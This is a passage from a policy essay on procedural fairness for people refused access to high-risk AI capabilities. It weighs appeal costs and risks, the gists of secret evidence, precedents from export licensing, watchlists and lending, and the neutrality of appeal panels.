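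Now suppose the company gives applicants who win their appeals only limited access, logging what they do, blocking the riskiest functions and capping their use of the model. If this keeps 70 percent of the benefit and removes 90 percent of the danger, the threshold rises sevenfold, to about 1,164. The same appeal process would produce $2.1 million of benefits and $1.8 million of harm. The $300,000 difference would cover the 417 appeals only if each cost less than about $700, which is too little for anything like a FINRA hearing.

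Ninety percent may be too high, since a user can copy a working exploit before anyone reads the log. Monitoring helps more against someone who needs months of assistance than against someone who needs one good answer. But even rough limits move the threshold further than most of the changes in the table, so a licensing body has reason to consider partial access before deciding that appeals are too dangerous.

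### Does the possibility of catastrophe defeat the calculation?

For some capabilities, no plausible threshold is high enough. If a wrongly approved biologist had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the expected cost would be $1 billion, or 100,000 times the value of access in the example. Restoring access for a few hundred honest users could not justify that risk.

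This would also rule out the original approvals. The hypothetical screening approves about 9,180 legitimate applicants and two malicious ones, or about 4,600 legitimate applicants for each malicious one. A body facing a risk of 100,000 to one should deal only with a small number of laboratories that it has inspected, rather than run an open programme with that screening. With so few applicants, it could handle each refusal carefully.

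The objection is much stronger in the middle of the range. If the harm from a wrongful admission is 1,000 times what a user gains, the programme is worth running but the appeal in the example isn't, because refused applicants are a riskier group than applicants in general. The licensing body could then limit the access a successful appeal grants, or demand proof that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from a client whom the reviewer finds and telephones independently. Cutting the success rate of malicious appellants from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the ratio at which the appeal stops being worthwhile to more than 1,600, if honest applicants could still meet the standard.

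Danger to the public has usually justified delaying a hearing but not denying one. In a footnote to *Goldberg*, the US Supreme Court cited cases in which officials had seized spoiled food or mislabelled vitamins first and heard the owner later. A refused applicant is already in a similar position to that owner, because she has no access while she waits to be heard. Telling her why she was refused need not give her the capability either, although some reasons could help an attacker.

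### Do appeals teach attackers the criteria?

An attacker who receives a specific reason for refusal can fix that problem and try again. In the example, suppose that reasons leaked from appeals help malicious applicants improve, so that screening catches 70 percent of them instead of 90. Six would then pass the initial screening instead of two, and the appeal would admit another 1.4. If all 5.4 extra admissions are attributed to the appeal, the threshold falls from 166 to 55.

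How much attackers learn from the reasons for a refusal depends on the criterion. Anthropic already publishes a list of the evidence it wants from testing firms, and knowing that a firm needs recent clients doesn't give an attacker any. Reasons are more dangerous when they reveal how the body detects lies, such as which detail gave away a forged passport. A body can tell applicants what evidence they lacked and be more careful about revealing its detection methods. Refusing to explain anything also protects less than it seems to, because a patient attacker can learn by applying several times under different names, which an honest researcher can't do.

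### Do applicants lose anything they had?

The courts in *Roth* and *McInnes* gave applicants little process because they were asking for something new. Existing users often have more to lose, but the $10,000 in the example is worth the same to a tester whether she is keeping it or getting it for the first time. A tester who is refused access can also lose clients to competitors who have the model.

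The best evidence of the harm caused by exclusion comes from the June 2026 bar on foreign nationals using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). More than 100 security experts and executives, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the US government to lift the restrictions (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). They argued that taking the best defensive tools away from defenders "without a good reason" was dangerous.

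The letter's signatories have a stake in the outcome, and the letter doesn't measure any losses. They said that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and that Chinese models were only months behind. If so, the applicants' case is weaker, because a refused defender can use an alternative and loses less. But an attacker whom the body wrongly approves also gains less, and it isn't clear which side of the ratio shrinks more.

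When access returned, it went first to organisations that the companies or the government already knew. Two weeks after the bar, the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, and said this shouldn't become the long-term default. Independent researchers and small firms are the least likely to be on such lists and the least able to pay for an appeal, so in the example they are likely to be in the half that never appeals.

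Official standing doesn't always help a foreign organisation either. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), although the institute wanted to evaluate the models, which isn't the same as applying for a user's licence.

An independent researcher who criticises an AI company and is then refused access without explanation cannot tell whether the two are connected. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets, as Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). That dispute is about publication terms and is not evidence that either company refuses access to its critics. If the licensing body has to give a reason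 for a refusal, the researcher can at least check whether it is true.

### Could more process mean fewer approvals?

Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that the decision would hurt the poor. He thought that if the government couldn't stop paying people without years of hearings, it would investigate them exhaustively before paying them anything, and many would never receive aid. An AI licensing body could react similarly to procedural requirements. It could close its programme to individuals, as OpenAI has done for new Daybreak Red applicants, or choose its users privately and never take applications.

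This is a good argument against making revocation very hard, because a body that can't remove a dangerous user quickly has to be surer about everyone at the start. It is a weaker argument against helping refused applicants, since a body that can easily correct its mistakes can be stricter in its first screening. But the help has to take little effort to provide. Holding a live hearing for each of the 816 refusals might well lead the body to stop accepting independent researchers, whose applications are the hardest to check.

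### A scale that rises with the stakes

The sensible response is to give many refused applicants limited procedural rights and a few extensive ones. The scale below starts with failed identity checks, which are probably the most common problem and the easiest to fix.

| Event | What the person stands to lose | What they should get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed identity check | Usually a few days | A message saying that the identity check failed, another attempt with a different document, and then a person to look at it |
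| Refusal | A new opportunity | Notice of the doubt before the decision, a chance to reply in writing, a specific reason, and one review by somebody else. A call if the refusal depends on doubting their honesty |
| Revocation | Work and income that already depend on access | Specific charges, the main evidence and a live hearing before access ends. In an emergency, suspension first and a hearing within days |
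| Exclusion by all providers | Any lawful way to use the capability | A full hearing with a lawyer, a chance to question witnesses, written findings by a neutral decision-maker, and a date for reconsideration |

An event's place on the scale should depend on its effect, not its name. If a body allows no second attempt at an identity check, failing the check amounts to a refusal, and the applicant should get the procedure for a refusal. Automation makes this more important. In *Adaptable Due Process*, Jason Parkin observes that welfare agencies came to cut off benefits through automated decisions that recipients found hard to challenge, and suggests that such changes may require weighing the *Mathews* factors again. An applicant whose passport a machine has rejected twice needs human review more than a third attempt.

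For ordinary refusals, school suspensions are a better model than court trials. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that pupils in Columbus, Ohio, should not have been suspended without a hearing. For a suspension of up to ten days, it required only that the school tell the pupil the accusation, explain the evidence if the pupil denied it, and listen to the pupil's side. A teacher could do this in one conversation, and a licensing body could do it in two emails. The body could easily handle 816 such exchanges a year.

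Exclusion by every provider calls for something close to a *Goldberg* hearing. The comparison isn't exact, because the US Supreme Court said in that case that even a blacklisted government contractor was not in the desperate position of someone on welfare, and a blacklisted tester is much like that contractor. The body could therefore reasonably exclude her for a short time while it prepares the hearing, but not for years based on an accusation she has never seen.

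A body that licenses help with pathogens can demand much stronger proof than one that licenses malware analysis, and can give successful applicants less access. But the greater danger doesn't give it a better reason to leave a refused biologist guessing whether the problem was her research plan or her identity documents.

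## What should an applicant be told when the reasons are sensitive?

If a licensing body refuses a biologist without giving reasons, she may spend a month rewriting her research plan when the problem was her passport. But a full explanation might expose an informant, help a forger do better next time, or confirm to someone planning an attack that a particular experiment would work.

Governments have refused people things on security grounds for decades, and courts have gradually pushed them towards a compromise called a gist, a summary of the secret evidence that tells the person enough to respond to it. American lenders have to give short, standardised reasons when they refuse credit. Either approach works better if the licensing body knows exactly what it is protecting.

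### What each kind of secret justifies hiding

Intelligence comes from informants, intercepted messages and police investigations. Suppose the police learn from an informant inside a ransomware gang that a penetration tester has sold it exploits, and they tell the licensing body. To protect the informant, the body has to withhold the informant's name and any detail that only a few people knew, but it can often still tell the tester what the accusation is. If the police are still investigating, the body may have to withhold the accusation too, because disclosing it would warn a guilty tester to destroy evidence. For much the same reason, US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported their transactions as suspicious. But investigations end, so the body should have to ask the police every few months whether it still needs to withhold the accusation.

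Fraud signals are clues that an applicant may be lying, such as the same laptop being used to submit several applications under different names. The licensing body should keep secret both the clue and how much weight it carries. An honest applicant rarely needs to know either. If the body suspects that her passport is forged, it can tell her that it couldn't confirm the passport is genuine and ask her to show it to a notary. She can then prove that it is without learning what raised the suspicion.

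Hazardous detail is technical information that would itself help someone cause harm. Suppose an applicant proposes five ways of altering a virus, and the body's experts worry about only one. Naming it would tell a malicious applicant, who could learn more by submitting several plans, which of the five the experts expect to work. The body could instead say that the plan includes work meant to make a virus spread more easily, which its published rules restrict. It would have no reason to withhold information about the applicant herself.

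A body that marks a whole file as secret ignores these distinctions. If the biologist's passport has expired and the police also have information about her, the body should still tell her about the passport. It should also tell her that a new passport won't be enough, or she will pay for one and then be refused again.

### Export licences

American exporters get unusually full notice when the government intends to refuse them a licence. A company that wants to sell a sensitive product abroad may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, which can consult intelligence about the buyer. The March 2026 version of BIS's *Part 750* requires the bureau to write to the applicant within five days of deciding that it intends to refuse. The letter must give the legal basis, the specific considerations behind the decision, any changes that would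 lead BIS to reconsider, the name of an official who can discuss the case, and the availability of an appeal. BIS can leave out specific considerations to protect national security or foreign policy, but that exception doesn't cover the rest of the letter.

The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS says by the 45th day that it has changed its mind, the refusal becomes final without another letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. Someone whose reply fails to persuade BIS may therefore never find out why it failed, which is a weakness in an otherwise good procedure.

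The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review applications too. If one of them recommends refusal, it has to give BIS its reasons and cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If it hasn't done so within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. A licensing body for AI should adopt a similar rule, especially if it reviews applications with the government, as Anthropic does for its top access tier. If an official objects without giving reasons, the body can't check the objection or explain it to the applicant.

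BIS treats applicants better than licence holders in one respect, since it can revoke a licence without notice. Most licensing law favours licence holders instead. BIS's approach makes some sense because an applicant, unlike a licence holder, can't legally ship the product while she waits. Courts have had little chance to rule on whether the notices are good enough, because Congress has exempted export licensing from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

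### Background checks for people who handle pathogens

Biologists in the United States already need individual approval to work with "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list that includes anthrax and ricin. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, mental health and classified records, according to its *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). The FBI reports the result to the federal health or agriculture authorities, who grant or deny access.

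The grounds for refusing access to select agents and toxins are public. The August 2026 version of the eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* requires the health authorities to refuse anyone in certain categories, including people with a serious criminal conviction and unlawful drug users. They may also refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of being a foreign agent, and anyone whose refusal they consider necessary for public health and safety.

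The statute behind the programme, section 262a of title 42 of the US Code, requires the health secretary to tell people promptly that they have been refused, but it doesn't expressly require reasons. Applicants can appeal in writing within 180 days, but the eCFR's *Administrative review* (2012) requires them to state the factual basis for the appeal, which is hard to do if they don't know why they were refused.

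During the appeal, the secretary can consider secret information if disclosing it could compromise national security or a police investigation. If the case goes to court, the judge can read the secret documents and decide that the applicant should see part of them. The government can then delete sensitive items or substitute a summary "to which the person may respond". The statute therefore allows a summary only after the applicant has lost both the first decision and the appeal. A licensing body should send the summary with the first notice, when mistakes are easiest to fix.

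By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people restricted, or about one in 177. An AI programme with open applications would probably refuse a larger share, because laboratories put forward the FBI's applicants only after deciding that they need access. The slides also list common mistakes on the form, such as forgetting to sign the fingerprint card, leaving out states where the applicant has lived, and entering nicknames. A licensing body could explain any of these mistakes in one line without revealing anything sensitive.

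### Evidence that the person never sees

William Greene was an engineer and senior manager at a company that made equipment for the US Navy. In 1953 the government withdrew his security clearance because of his alleged past association with communists. He lost his job and ended up as a draftsman on about a quarter of his old salary. He could bring a lawyer and witnesses to his hearings, but the government relied on reports from informants he never saw, and apparently the members of the hearing board had never seen them either.

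In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene. It reasoned that informants may be mistaken or malicious, and that the accused needs to know the evidence to show that it is untrue. But the Court held only that neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised this kind of hearing, and didn't decide whether the Constitution forbids it.

President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that required a statement of reasons as detailed as national security permits. It generally let contractors' employees question their accusers, with an exception for confidential informants. The government still issues statements of reasons in clearance cases. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ*, people who receive one dated 9 December 2024 or later can reply in writing and can also choose to appear by video before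 the agency decides.

The D.C. Circuit considered what due process requires in a national security case in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. A committee of federal departments, known as CFIUS, decided that the purchase threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had submitted evidence and given the committee a presentation, but it had never seen the government's evidence. The court held that due process required the government to tell Ralls about the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

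The ruling gave Ralls no right to classified information, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek*. Before the ruling, the committee had typically shared nothing. Afterwards, the government gave Ralls a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege over only parts of two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. This suggests that much of what the government had withheld from Ralls was not very sensitive.

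Ralls already owned the wind farms, which gave it a property right that a first-time AI applicant lacks. But a licensing body could still disclose the evidence that isn't secret, as the court ordered in Ralls's case.

### The No Fly List

The No Fly List bars people from flights to, from, within or over the United States. Before 2015, someone turned away at an airport could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, which replied with a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. Some courts held that this violated due process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016).

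The government then changed the procedure, and *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019) describes the new one. The government now first tells the person by letter that they are on the list. If they ask for more, it sends a second letter that identifies which of four criteria it applied and sometimes summarises the unclassified evidence. The person can reply, and then the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes a final decision that a court can review. The government also told several of the people who had sued that they weren't on the list.

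Four US citizens who remained on it argued that the new procedure was still unfair. Three had received fairly detailed summaries, for example of statements they had allegedly made to the FBI about weapons training in Somalia. The fourth had learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen in 2010.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, held that people on the list are presumptively entitled to all the reasons and to the original evidence. But the government can withhold classified information that truly affects national security if it takes reasonable steps to keep the procedure fair. In an earlier case, the Treasury froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon and left it largely to guess why. The court said the Treasury could have reduced the unfairness by providing an unclassified summary or letting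 a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. The four men in *Kashem* lost because the court found that the procedure they received was constitutionally sufficient, or that any error made no difference.

The ACLU (2019), the civil liberties group that represented the men, said the decision let the government hide behind "overblown secrecy claims". The government had never charged any of them with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

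The sentence about Yemen is a borderline case. It gave the man a place, a year and a topic, so he could have sent proof of why he went, though none of the four sent evidence with their replies. But if an informant had placed him at a training camp on a particular day, he would not have known that he needed to show where he was that day. A good test for a gist is whether an innocent person who reads it would know what evidence to send.

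The history of the list also suggests that officials can overestimate how much they need to hide. The government used to refuse to confirm to people it suspected of planning terrorism that they were on the list, though anyone who had been turned away at the gate had presumably guessed. It now tells them.

### Gists and special advocates in Europe

In some cases, European courts require that people be told the gist of the case against them. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial, the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must be told enough about the allegations to answer them. The evidence can stay secret, but if the decision depends mainly on secret evidence, the government must disclose more than general assertions. Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the same rule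 to suspects under control orders, which imposed long curfews and other restrictions.

The EU's Court of Justice set a similar minimum in *ZZ* (2013), for a man Britain had refused to let back in. The authorities had to tell him the essence of the grounds for the refusal, in a way that took account of the need to keep the evidence confidential.

British courts don't apply this minimum to everyone. In 2006 the Home Office withdrew the security clearance of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, after the police arrested two of his relatives over an alleged plot to blow up airliners. Tariq claimed discrimination, and the Home Office defended itself partly with secret evidence. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court held, with Lord Kerr dissenting, that Tariq had no absolute right to a gist because the case did not involve his liberty. Someone refused access to an AI capability is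 in a position much closer to Tariq's than to a detainee's, so a British court might well allow a licensing body to disclose less than a gist. The body should usually provide one anyway, since a gist takes little work to write and can prevent mistakes.

When part of a British case is secret, the court can use a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who represents the interests of the person excluded from that part. The advocate can talk to the person freely until the government hands over the secret material, but then generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. In closed hearings, the advocate argues that the government should disclose more and challenges the evidence that stays secret.

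Some of the strongest critics of this system have served in it. Ian Macdonald resigned as a special advocate in 2004, saying that the role gave "a false legitimacy" to indefinite detention without knowledge of the accusations. In 2011 most of the special advocates then serving told the government that closed procedures were "inherently unfair". Once they had read the secret evidence, they couldn't ask the person whose interests they represented about it, and they had little practical ability to call evidence of their own. For example, an advocate might read a claim that the person met a gang member in Leeds in May, but be unable to ask the person whether they were in Leeds then.

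A gist fixes part of this problem because, before the advocate reads the file, the applicant can tell them where they were. Even without a gist, an advocate can notice that a source contradicts itself or that an analyst has confused two people with similar names. But special advocates are expensive, and a licensing body would struggle to supply one for every refusal, so it would make sense to reserve them for applicants who are shut out of every provider's models because of secret intelligence.

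### Short reasons from lenders

Federal rules require American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the regulation quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and says that more than four are unlikely to help. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was still publishing this commentary in August 2026.

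The reasons a lender gives must be the real ones. If a scoring system marked someone down for the age of their car, the lender must say "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. When a lender uses both an automated score and a human assessment, the reasons must come from whichever one the applicant failed. A lender that had enough information to decide can't blame an incomplete application. OpenAI's message that either a researcher's identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible would probably fail these standards, because it left unclear which reason applied.

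A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. A separate law requires lenders to disclose that they used information from an outside source, such as a credit report.

Short standard reasons would suit a licensing body well. It could write them in advance and check each one for anything useful to an attacker, which is safer than having a busy employee write a new explanation each time. It could also count how often it used each reason. Staff might pick the nearest reason when the real one isn't on the list, but the body could reduce that risk by adding a line for the specific fact.

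Lenders increasingly leave credit decisions to software they don't fully understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), catalogued under NCLC, says that lenders who use complex algorithms still owe applicants specific reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A second circular told lenders not to rely on a sample form's list of reasons if the real reason wasn't on it.

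The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, and the NCLC, a consumer law centre, points out that the agency didn't question the content of any of them in its notice. The regulation and its commentary remain in effect, so lenders still have to give their actual reasons, whatever software they use. Consumers have lost only the agency's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, and their lawyers can still make the same argument from the regulation.

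Colorado's amended AI law goes further. From 1 January 2027, it will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A licensing body could safely show applicants a wrong date of birth and let them correct it, but it couldn't safely disclose every fraud signal, because some applicants are trying to work out how to get past the checks.

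The withdrawn guidance is still sound advice for a licensing body. If a model gives an applicant a high risk score that nobody can explain, the body should look more closely, and refuse only if a person finds a ground that the body can state, at least to a reviewer.

### One refusal, written three ways

Suppose a self-employed security researcher applies for help with exploit development. The licensing body finds that her business registration gives a different year of birth from her passport. Its software also links her, through her laptop, to an account that an AI company closed for ransomware development. The body doesn't know that a clerk mistyped her year of birth, or that she bought the laptop second-hand in March. The table shows three notices the body could send.

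| Version | What the notice says | What she could do | What an attacker would learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare refusal | "We are unable to approve your application at this time." | Guess. She would probably reapply with the same documents and the same laptop, and fail again | That something went wrong |
| Usable gist | "We intend to refuse your application for two reasons. The year of birth on your business registration does not match your passport. We have also linked you to an account closed for misuse. Please send a corrected registration, and list any devices, payment cards, accounts or internet connections that you have shared or acquired second-hand this year. We are not saying how we found the link, because that would help people avoid our checks. Please reply within 21 days." | Correct the registration, and send the receipt for the laptop | That the body has found a link,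 but not what kind |
| Over-disclosure | "Your laptop matches one used on 9 February by Daniel Reed, whose account was closed for building ransomware. We flag any device that a closed account has used in the past 180 days." | Explain the laptop in one email | To change laptops or wait six months. The notice also accuses a named person who may be innocent |

The usable gist helps the applicant almost as much as over-disclosure does. It covers several kinds of link, so it doesn't reveal which kind the licensing body found. A malicious applicant would learn that he needs to replace his equipment, but a careful one would probably do that after any refusal.

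The gist doesn't help every applicant respond. The researcher might not remember the laptop, or the link might come from a shared office network she can't investigate. Her failure to explain it would then be weak evidence against her, and the body should look again at how strong the link is. The body could also let her prove her good faith another way, such as with a client's confirmation.

If the body can't reveal a reason, it should tell the applicant that there is another one. If it mentioned only the year of birth, because that reason is easy to explain and gives nothing away, she would fix the registration, apply again and be refused a second time, still knowing nothing about the link.

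### The least a notice should contain

FINRA must tell applicants the specific grounds it is considering before it refuses them, and a licensing body could send its notice at the same stage. BIS's letter to exporters is a good starting point for the contents. A minimum notice would have six parts:

1. The decision. The notice says whether the body has refused the application, intends to refuse it, or simply couldn't confirm who the applicant is.
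2. The category of ground, from a published list such as identity, qualifications, intended use, past conduct, or a link to another person or account. The body adds the specific fact unless it is sensitive.
3. What would cure the problem. This could be a document, a different identity check or a narrower request. If nothing would help for now, the notice says so and gives a date when the applicant can try again.
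4. What the body has withheld, and why. The notice says whether it is protecting intelligence, fraud signals or hazardous detail, and when somebody will check whether the secrecy is still necessary.
5. The deadline for replying, and when the body will decide if it hears nothing.
6. The route of appeal, including whether the person who hears the appeal will see the withheld material.

The fourth part needs an exception, because a suspect who is told that the body is protecting intelligence learns that somebody may be investigating him. In such a case the body could state in the notice only that it has withheld some of its reasons, and record the explanation in the file for whoever hears the appeal.

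## Who should hear the case, and what should an appeal be able to change?

A clear notice lets a refused tester write a reply, but the reply only helps her if someone who reads it can change the decision. The researcher on OpenAI's forum complained about a failed check that the company's support staff could not override. A licensing body therefore has to decide who hears appeals and what they can order.

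### Written appeals and calls

Most appeals, like most refusals, need only a written exchange, which is also easier for someone who lives several time zones away or needs time to write in a second language.

A conversation works better when the body doubts the applicant's honesty, mainly because it allows follow-up questions. A panel member can ask a tester how she found one of the flaws described in her report and what she tried first. Someone who had copied the report would struggle to answer, but might get a second forged document accepted. Half an hour on video would usually be enough, and the body should record the call so a later reviewer can check it.

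The hypothetical licensing body discussed earlier receives 417 appeals a year, or about eight a week. If half of those people wanted a half-hour call, the panel would spend about two hours a week on calls, plus preparation. The panel could therefore offer a call to anyone who asked for one. Live hearings with witnesses can take days, so the scale proposed earlier reserves them for revocations and exclusion by all providers.

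### Human review of automated failures

A person who reviews a failed identity check needs to see the original images and be able to override the software. A reviewer who sees only the words "document failed" will nearly always accept that result. Showing the reviewer the passport before the software's result would be better.

Software can also catch forgeries that fool people. The reviewer should therefore be free to override a rejection caused by a blurred photo or a misspelled name, but should ask for a different kind of proof if the software flags a possible forgery.

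The body should count these overrides by country and type of document. If reviewers override half of the rejections of one country's passports, the software is probably at fault, and the body should recheck everyone rejected for that reason, including people who never complained.

### Who has to prove what

FINRA puts the burden of proof on the applicant in membership cases and on its own Enforcement department in disciplinary ones. A refusal of AI access can raise both kinds of question. An applicant for AI access should have to prove who she is, what she is qualified to do and why she wants the capability, because she has the evidence. If the licensing body thinks she forged a reference or works with a ransomware gang, it should have to support the accusation, since an innocent person can rarely prove that she has no such connection.

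"More likely than not" is the wrong standard for granting access, though. Suppose a wrongful approval does 100 times as much harm as a rightful one does good. Approving the tester is then worthwhile only if there is less than about a 1 percent chance that she is malicious. A body that puts the chance at 20 percent should refuse her, even though she is probably innocent.

But it should not record that she is a forger. The body could refuse her on a reasonable suspicion based on specific facts and record an unresolved doubt. It should record misconduct only if it finds misconduct more likely than not. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) that the US terrorist watchlist also uses a reasonable-suspicion standard. Such a low standard catches many innocent people, so an unresolved doubt should expire after six months unless the body renews it on current facts.

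The panel should have to find misuse more likely than not before it revokes access. If it has only a serious suspicion, it can switch off the riskiest functions and leave the rest available.

### Bringing a representative

Brokers may bring a lawyer to a FINRA hearing, but they have no right to be given one if they can't afford to hire one. Jeffrey Stanley, the former broker who represented himself in the case where FINRA issued order 26-13, complained that this put people like him at a systematic disadvantage. Part of his defence was that he had relied on legal advice, and he had no lawyer to check which documents were confidential. The hearing officer, Brian Craig, replied that parties in civil cases generally have no constitutional right to a lawyer.

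A licensing body should tell applicants that they can bring anyone they like, including a colleague who understands the technical work better than a lawyer would. PCLOB (2025), the federal board that oversees counterterrorism programmes, recommended that the government clearly tell people challenging watchlist decisions that they can hire a lawyer, and study whether lawyers with security clearances could represent them.

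Paying for lawyers is harder to justify in ordinary refusals. A lawyer adds little to a dispute about a misspelled name, and the body would probably respond by sending its own lawyer. The body should pay for a lawyer when it proposes to exclude someone from every provider's models and that person can't afford one.

### Can the body's own employees be neutral?

Stanley relied on two Supreme Court cases about judicial bias. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for breaking the alcohol laws and received a fee only if he convicted them. The fines also helped fund the village. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), a coal company was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict when its chairman spent about $3 million helping to elect a new judge to the state's highest court. The judge then voted for the company. In both cases, the Court held that the risk of bias violated due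 process, without requiring proof that the judge was actually biased.

Stanley thought FINRA's power over its hearing officers' pay and promotion gave the officers a similar interest. Craig rejected this, even assuming that the Constitution binds FINRA. He wrote that adjudicators are not biased under either case simply because of who employs them. He cited a federal appeals court's ruling that a municipal judge is not biased merely because the city gets much of its revenue from fines and fees.

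Craig was probably right about the law. A hearing officer who earns the same salary whatever the verdict has a much weaker motive to rule against the accused than a mayor who loses his fee by acquitting. According to FINRA's *Office of Hearing Officers*, FINRA also keeps hearing officers out of investigations and physically separates them from its other departments. Only its chief executive can dismiss them, and they can appeal a dismissal to a committee of its board. But all these protections operate inside FINRA. When Stanley asked every FINRA adjudicator to step aside, the Chief Hearing Officer, who is also a FINRA adjudicator, decided the motion.

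Adjudicators at an AI licensing body would have another reason to favour refusal, which neither *Tumey* nor *Caperton* covers. If they admit someone who then attacks a hospital, journalists will ask who approved him, but hardly anyone will notice if they refuse an honest tester. A fixed salary doesn't remove that pressure. Long fixed terms for panel members would help, as would publishing estimates of wrongful refusals as prominently as cases of misuse.

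### Panel members who sell the capability

FINRA has so many member firms that it can normally find industry panellists with no connection to the case. An AI licensing body would have much more difficulty, because few companies sell the most dangerous capabilities, and many of the people who understand those capabilities best work for one of these companies, used to, or hope to.

An OpenAI employee on the panel might want to approve a paying customer, or to refuse a firm whose security product competes with OpenAI's. If OpenAI had already turned the applicant down, the employee might be reluctant to say a colleague was wrong. A working penetration tester would understand the field and wouldn't be selling the models, but might compete with the applicant for clients.

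The Supreme Court similarly condemned giving one person power over the business of another, "and especially of a competitor", in *Carter Coal*. Hammond (2016) argues in *Double Deference in Administrative Law* that this passage is better understood as a concern with fair procedure, including a neutral decision-maker.

The body should exclude from the panel anyone who works for or owns shares in a company that sells the capability, or who has done either in the past two years. Shares matter because people often keep them after they leave a company. The same rule should cover employees and shareholders of the applicant's competitors, and the applicant should see each member's declared interests in time to object. For a year after leaving the panel, members should not be able to join a company whose cases they heard.

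These rules would exclude some of the best experts from the panel, but it could still call them as witnesses. That would be fairer, because the applicant would hear what they said and could answer it.

### The boards proposed for an AI self-regulator

The proposals for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) rely mainly on its board and funding to keep it independent. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes Hassabis's version.

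| Design | Who governs | Who pays | Who decides disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA | 12 public governors and 10 from the industry | The brokerage industry | A hearing panel, then the NAC, the SEC and a court |
| Hassabis | Independent technical experts, open-source representatives and presumably AI companies | The leading AI companies | Not described, by Thomas's account of the proposals |
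| Thomas | Independent governors, who outnumber elected industry governors by two or three | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy | The board, then the supervising agency and a court |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Separate institutions for standards and testing, with seats for allied governments and public interest groups | Neutral funders for the standards, industry for shared testing tools | Not covered |

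Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. The supervising agency could veto candidates, but only the board could remove a sitting governor. His levy would also reduce any single AI company's influence over the budget.

Critics doubt that seats on a board are enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also report a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest over time. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites the broader criticism that SROs are opaque private bodies with powers that belong to government, though it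 concludes that one might suit AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes several specialised private bodies rather than a single powerful board. Each would answer to an agency that already knows the field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. The agency would either make any decision to exclude an AI developer from the market itself or promptly review the decision before it took effect.

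Thomas's plan has the most detailed protection against capture, but it sends contested cases to the same board that approves the rules. Developers, most of whom would have a vote, might accept that, but a refused user would be asking the board to admit that its rule or its staff had been wrong. The board should approve the rules and leave individual appeals to a separate panel. A committee with equal numbers from user associations and public interest groups, and none from AI companies, could choose the panel's members, subject to the agency's veto.

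### How often do appeals correct mistakes?

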